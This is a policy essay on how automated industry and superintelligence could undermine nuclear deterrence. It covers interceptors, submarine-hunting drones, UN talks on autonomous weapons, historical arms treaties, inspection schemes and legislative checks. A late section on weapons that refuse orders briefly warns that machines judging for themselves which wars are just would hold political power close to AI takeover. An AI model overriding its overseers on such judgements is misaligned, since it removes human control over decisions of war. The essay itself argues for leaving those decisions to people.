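Situational Awareness claims that a state with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find every submarine, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile left. Only the interceptors follow directly from having more factories, because the sensors and drones would also need better technology than anyone has.

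An automated economy could probably make thousands of missile interceptors, which might be enough to stop a small nuclear strike. Suppose an invader faces 40 warheads launched by the country it attacks, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the invader fires five interceptors at each warhead and their failures are independent, each warhead has a 0.24 per cent chance (0.3⁵) of getting past all five, and there is about a 91 per cent chance that none of the 40 gets through. That takes 200 interceptors, or 2,200 if every warhead comes with ten decoys that look just like it. In the early 2020s the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles.

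This calculation is weak because it assumes that interceptor failures are unrelated. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool others of the same design. If there is a one in ten chance that all the interceptors share such a flaw, the attacker has at least a one in ten chance of losing cities, however many interceptors it builds. The attacker can't fully test them against the enemy's real missiles before the war. Few leaders would take that risk to capture a neighbour whose factories would add only as much as seven months of growth.

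The defender could also use weapons that avoid the interceptors, such as low-flying cruise missiles or Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing that would travel under the sea towards coastal cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s failed to produce a reliable shield despite heavy spending, although much of its difficulty was cost, which automation would reduce.

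If an attacker could find and destroy nuclear weapons before launch, its interceptors would have fewer missiles to stop. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explain that mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because they are hard to find and to track for long enough to attack. AI could search satellite images for missile launchers, and uncrewed vessels could follow submarines. But the attacker would have to locate almost every weapon at the same time. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about five would survive. At 99 per cent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived.

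Mass production might help an attacker find submarines. Suppose submarines patrol 10 million square kilometres, about a quarter of the North Atlantic. If an underwater drone could detect them within five kilometres, covering the whole area would take about 127,000 drones. If it could detect a very quiet submarine only within one kilometre, it would take more than 3 million. An industrial explosion might supply either number, but the drones would also need energy for months at sea and a way to report through water, which blocks most radio signals. The defender could sink the drones, release decoys that sound like submarines, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home.

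Missile defenses are more worrying when combined with strikes on an enemy's launchers. An attack that destroyed 95 of 100 launchers would leave the interceptors with only a few missiles to stop. North Korea, with perhaps 50 warheads, would be much more exposed than Russia, which has more than 4,000. To overcome a large arsenal, an attacker would probably need a major technological lead that the other side couldn't copy, as well as more factories.

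### How a frightened nuclear state might react

An attempt to defeat a nuclear arsenal could make nuclear war more likely even before it succeeded. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state has more reason to accept risky automation if it doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. It might let machines detect an attack or even order a launch. A false alarm would then leave people little time to stop a war, and operators might trust the machine over their own judgement.

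The same researchers expect a state facing a much stronger conventional force to rely more on its nuclear weapons. It could threaten to use them early in a war, move them closer to the front, or let local commanders decide when to fire. Each step would make its threats more credible and accidents more likely. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within two years would face the worst form of the commitment problem, because it might think it had to use its weapons while they still worked. Frightened leaders might attack even if the rival could still retaliate, which would be disastrous for everyone.

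### States without nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Roughly three dozen others have some promise of protection from one of them, mostly through NATO or an alliance with the United States. Most countries have neither, including many that border a stronger state. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. These did not include a promise to fight for Ukraine, and Russia later invaded despite its assurances.

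An ally's promise to defend a country is also weaker when keeping it could mean losing the ally's own cities. Machine forces could help by making conventional aid less costly. By Zegart's reasoning, an ally could more believably promise to keep sending drones for years. But robots would be poor replacements for the American soldiers once stationed in Germany. If an invader destroyed a robot garrison, no American soldiers would die, and the ally would find it easier to stay out of the war. A country that relied on an ally's protection might do better to ask for a few thousand soldiers than for a million machines.

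Some threatened states would probably try to get the bomb. Japan and South Korea have the industry and expertise to build one fairly quickly, and about three quarters of South Koreans have told pollsters they want their country to have nuclear weapons. Poorer states would need longer. Building the weapons would create the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to preventive war, because a neighbour planning to invade would have to attack before the first bomb was ready.

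A small state could also prepare to strike the power stations and chip plants that a machine-rich attacker values most. A few hundred missiles could set back the attacker's growth by months. That threat might deter an attack for economic gain, but it would do less to stop a ruler who wanted the land for its own sake and whose factories could soon repair the damage.

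## What could lower the risk?

Current treaty talks deal with human control over autonomous weapons and would not limit how many states can build. Past limits on weapon numbers have held for about fifteen years at a time, but a state that could switch its factories to weapons within months could quickly break one. Countries at risk of attack can do more for themselves, by stockpiling parts and explosives and getting their own automated factories early.

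### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. For more than ten years, its members have discussed adding autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

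A group of government experts adopted a draft by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting, the group's chair lists the draft's contents as a definition, the laws of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and responsibility for what the weapons do. Nothing on the list concerns the number of weapons. The definition in an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), depends on what a weapon can do by itself, so it applies equally to one drone and to ten million.

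American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check targets found by AI before an attack, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. But any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

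*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, states only had to "elaborate" an instrument, and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but press reports describe the same outcome.

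The experts now have two years and can still recommend a binding agreement, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But Russia can veto such an agreement, and in September it told the other members that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report.

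In October 2026, 163 states backed a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an agreement. The states that want a treaty could write one quickly outside the forum where Russia has a veto, as others did when they banned cluster bombs in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they are also the states most able to build a very large machine force.

### Why human control need not mean fewer weapons

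A treaty could require a person to approve every attack, but even a very large number of attacks would need few approvers. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations. At that rate, one person could approve 1,440 attacks in an eight-hour shift, and about 700 people could approve a million a day. If the treaty required five minutes of thought for each attack, approving a million a day would take about 10,400 people, which is still small for an army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" is already coming to mean someone who presses a button with little idea why the machine chose the target.

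Requiring a person to approve each attack would still make a machine force somewhat weaker. Every drone would need a link to a person until the moment of approval, so jamming would stop more of them. But a government losing drones this way could change their software to let them attack without approval, and an inspector looking at the wreckage might find no sign of the change.

A ban on machines that target people would do more to prevent conquest. An attacker could still use autonomous drones against tanks and radars, but it could not legally leave armed robots to guard streets and checkpoints unsupervised. The attacker would need more people for the occupation, which is already the hardest part of a conquest to automate.

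Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed human control when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. If both governments kept to the agreement, they would be less likely to end up in a war started by a machine. It would not prevent a war of conquest, because a president could still order a million drones across a border.

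### The Washington Naval Treaty

The five largest naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The three biggest navies scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, and saved a lot of money.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. It hardly needed them for battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats can watch. It worked less well for smaller ships. It allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so navies competed to build those until a second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers in the three largest fleets. Some governments also cheated on size. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British there found that it was over the limit.

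Japanese naval officers resented the smaller share of warships that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed their country. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty had slowed the arms race and reduced its cost while all five governments wanted limits, but it gave the other four no way to hold Japan to them once Japan wanted to leave.

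### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed a much more detailed treaty in 1990. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. No single country could have more than about a third of all the tanks in the area. The aim was to prevent a surprise attack, so the treaty covered the weapons an army needs to seize ground quickly.

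Governments told one another what weapons they had and where they kept them, and inspectors could visit at short notice. The members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Before signing, though, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. Russia, angry about NATO's expansion, stopped taking part in 2007 and formally left in November 2023, during its war against Ukraine. The NATO members then suspended the treaty.

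This is the best model for a limit on machine forces, but small drones are much harder to count than tanks. A tank weighs 40 tonnes or more and usually stays at a known base, while a government could keep quadcopters in any warehouse. Inspectors would have a better chance of counting ground robots and large attack drones.

Fast industrial growth would also make a treaty limit on the size of armed forces easier to break. Suppose the treaty allowed each state a force worth a tenth of its yearly output. If a state's output then doubled every year, after three years it could build a second force of that size with less than five days of output. Its rivals would have little warning beyond the months it needed to convert its factories.

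A ceiling could also be set too low. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a ceiling of three units for each side would be more dangerous than a ceiling of five, which would let the defender hold every place. Negotiators could avoid this problem by limiting long-range attack drones but not interceptors or fixed guns. They could also agree to keep ground robots away from borders, although lorries could carry the robots 100 kilometres in a couple of hours.

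### What inspectors could count

If weapons are too quick to build, a treaty could limit the means of building them. The Allies tried this with Germany after the First World War. They banned it from making tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and their inspectors checked its industry until 1927. But German firms kept their skills by designing submarines through a Dutch company and building aircraft near Moscow.

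A later attempt worked much better because it covered only one product. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what came out of its gates for 13 years. But if an automated economy had 10,000 factories that could make weapons, the same method would take up to 300,000 inspectors. Cameras and AI could replace most of them if the host government believed they weren't being used to steal its designs.

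Inspectors would therefore have to choose what to watch:

| What to count | How to check it | Why the count could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | Satellite images and fuel deliveries | The same electricity can run homes or arms plants |
| Factories and robots | Satellite images, then visits | The same machines can make cars or missiles |
| AI chips | Sales records and visits to data centres | Drones can use much weaker chips |
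| Explosives plants | Visits and records of ingredients | Mines and quarries need explosives too |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium for bombs. This could slow the growth of a robot workforce that relied on data centres. On Binder's central estimate, a cap of 600,000 chips would limit robots to replacing about 10 million workers. The same number of chips could run more robots as AI became more efficient, and the state would also have to give up the other uses of any chips it went without.

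Export controls on chips would do little to limit the weapons themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the American controls with the computer that Shield AI lists for its V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms. The controls applied to chips that could do at least 4,800 trillion operations a second, while the drone needed only 100 trillion. The researchers expected Chinese firms to soon make a chip equivalent to the drone's.

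Explosives are a better target. A state that could make only 50,000 tonnes a year could fill about 1.7 million drones of the Shahed's size, at 30 kilograms each. That would seriously limit its ability to bomb distant cities. But the same amount would fill 33 million quadcopters at 1.5 kilograms each, so the limit would do much less to prevent a land invasion. The government could also divert explosives from mining.

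International inspectors already check civilian industry for chemical weapons, making more than 200 visits in a normal year to plants that produce goods such as plastics and pesticides. They don't need to limit the size of the industry, because every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has promised to have no chemical weapons. But most states will want to keep some ordinary explosives and drones, so inspectors would have to decide whether a factory was making too many, which would give governments much more to argue about.

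A limit on factories or electricity would be simpler to write but would make people poorer. Governments might accept it only after a frightening crisis, by which time one of them might already be far ahead.

The US-China talks on AI don't cover any of this. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and they still had to settle its details on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Such a channel could help if drones crossed a border by mistake. It might also lead to a larger agreement, as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on missiles nine years later. But nine years would be far too slow if industry doubled every year. For now, Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump rejects any "globalist regulation" of AI.

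### People at the front

Domestic laws could restore some of the danger to a country's own people that machines remove from war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments keep a meaningful number of their own people near any autonomous weapons they send into battle, and that they avoid forming combat units made up only of machines. They also want manufacturers to avoid building machines that can operate far from friendly soldiers.

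Some of those soldiers would die when a robot could have taken their place, and it would be difficult to defend that choice to their families. A government could also obey the rule but defeat its purpose by sending very few people. If it sent one soldier for every 100 machines, an occupying force of 800,000 robots would need only 8,000 soldiers, and commanders could keep them in bunkers.

A narrower law might be easier to justify. It could let a state use machines alone on its own territory but require soldiers in any force that crosses a border. This would not constrain a defending state unless it wanted to counterattack across the border. Like all such laws, it would restrain only governments that obey their own courts.

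The same researchers want governments to publish which autonomous weapons they have deployed, how independently the weapons act and what happened when they were used. They also want independent observers in command centres and access for journalists. These measures would partly make up for the lack of human witnesses in a war fought by machines. The reports could also reveal the weapons' locations to the enemy, so governments would probably delay them until it was too late for the public to influence the war.

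### Votes before wars

Many countries already require parliament to approve the use of force, but some of these rules assume that soldiers will do the fighting. German law requires parliament's consent for armed operations abroad, which it defines as operations in which soldiers take part or are likely to. A force without soldiers might fall outside that definition.

A 1973 US law gives the president 60 days to get approval from Congress once American forces enter "hostilities". During the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration passed that deadline and argued that the law didn't apply, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and had suffered no casualties. A president with an army of machines could make the same argument about a much bigger war.

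Legislators could close this gap by defining war according to its effect on the other country. They could require a vote before the government sends any weapon, crewed or uncrewed, to take or hold foreign land. The two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 aim instead to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military as it adopts AI. Congress has not passed either.

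A parliamentary vote can stop a government from using force, as when the British parliament refused to support air strikes on Syria in August 2013. But a vote can also be a formality, as when Russia's upper house unanimously approved the use of troops abroad two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Weapons that refuse orders

Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and engineers could try to build machines that do the same. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, especially when the agents work for a government.

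Machines that refuse illegal orders would be most useful during an occupation. International law forbids an occupier to shoot prisoners or deport the inhabitants, and a machine could often recognise an order to do either. If it refused, the occupier would have to find people willing to carry out the order.

An order to invade would be harder for a drone to refuse. Leaders nearly always claim that they are defending their country, and a drone carrying out one small part of the plan could not check whether that was true. Courts have disagreed about whether soldiers may refuse to take part in a war because they believe it is illegal. In 2007 an American military judge would not let Lieutenant Ehren Watada argue at his trial that the Iraq war was illegal. Two years earlier, Germany's highest administrative court had sided with Major Florian Pfaff, who refused to work on software that he thought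 might support the same war. The court relied on his freedom of conscience, so its reasoning would not apply to a machine.

A simpler method would be to lock the machines so that they could not work abroad without codes held by a legislature. American nuclear weapons have needed codes since the 1960s. A lock would not rely on drones to apply international law correctly. But a government that controlled the factories could remove the lock or build new machines without one, and its neighbours could not reliably check the software in millions of weapons.

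Refusal could also endanger the country that owns the machines. An enemy might fake evidence that a counterattack was unlawful, so that the defending drones stopped when they were most needed. And machines that decided for themselves which wars were just would have a lot of political power, which is close to the AI takeover that many people fear. It would be safer to have them refuse only a short list of obvious crimes and leave decisions about war to people.

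### Stockpiles and allies

A threatened country can store weapons without its neighbour's agreement. A million quadcopters at $500 each would cost $500 million, and would last about 100 days if used as fast as the two armies in Ukraine together use them. With 1.5 kilograms of explosive in each, they would need 1,500 tonnes, more than a third of what the new Swedish plant should make in a year.

Finished drones soon go out of date, so a country would do better to store much of its stockpile as motors, chips and explosives, with workshops ready to assemble them. Explosives can last for decades in good conditions. The country would also need interceptors to protect its cities, which cost more. Stockpiles could fail if the enemy destroyed a few large depots at the start of a war, or if having them led the government to think it could wait while its neighbour's industry kept growing.

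Allies could station their own soldiers in a country at risk of attack. Germany is moving a brigade of about 5,000 people to Lithuania and plans to finish in 2027. Like the American troops in Cold War Germany, these soldiers would be there to draw their own country into the war if their host were attacked. The deployment costs Germany money and puts its soldiers in danger, and a future German government could still bring them home.

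Other countries can also make conquest less profitable. They can refuse to buy goods from captured mines and factories, and keep selling metals and oil to states that might otherwise seize these resources. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but this didn't make Russia leave Ukraine. Economic punishment would probably work better against a state that still needed foreign chips and magnets than against one that could make everything itself.

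### Sharing automated industry

Letting other countries begin sooner is the most direct way to shrink a head start. With yearly doubling, a leader that sold the robots and software to an equal neighbour after six months instead of two years would have a 1.4-fold advantage rather than a fourfold one. Smaller shifts in power also give frightened governments less reason to start a preventive war.

The leading state would give up the least by sharing its robots at the beginning, when even a few could grow into a large industry. Giving away a tenth of them would cause it to lose about eight weeks of growth. Its companies might prefer to sell the robots for a profit.

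A country that supplies robot factories to others could ask for inspections in return. Starting in 1953, the United States, under its Atoms for Peace policy, offered other countries nuclear technology if they promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, and international inspections later became part of such deals. Many countries got reactors and never built a bomb. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Robot factories would be far easier to misuse than a reactor, because the country that received them would already be allowed to make almost anything with them.

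A supplier of AI-run factories would have to choose recipients carefully, because it could end up arming the next aggressor or building up industry in a country that an aggressor was about to conquer. The supplier might also keep a way to switch the factories off. This would protect against misuse but leave the recipient dependent on the supplier's goodwill.

### Would restraint help the aggressor?

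The usual objection to all these limits is that only decent governments would obey them. A democracy that kept soldiers at the front, published its deployments and held back its factories could lose to a dictatorship that did none of these things. Trump put a version of this bluntly in November 2026, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

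Countries that feel threatened often give up limits they once accepted. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster bombs in 2025. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia, which never joined. Their governments decided that keeping to the ban made them easier to attack.

The history of biological weapons also supports the objection. President Nixon gave them up in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Cheating didn't let the Soviet Union defeat the United States, which still had nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons that gave up a machine force could be left without a deterrent if a rival cheated.

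But the objection applies much less to some measures than to others. Stockpiles and allied troops make a threatened country stronger. A country that requires a vote before invading another can still defend itself without delay. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues think militaries will inevitably use autonomous weapons widely, and they mainly want to influence how.

When a limit would weaken a state, the best solution is to make the limit depend on what other states do. When Japan refused to sign a new naval treaty in 1936, the United States, Britain and France agreed on a maximum gun size that would rise if Japan didn't accept it. Japan didn't, and the limit went up the following year. A treaty on machine forces could also set ceilings that rise if other states don't accept them. But each government would have to keep enough factories ready to catch up, and its rivals might see those factories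 as preparation for an attack.
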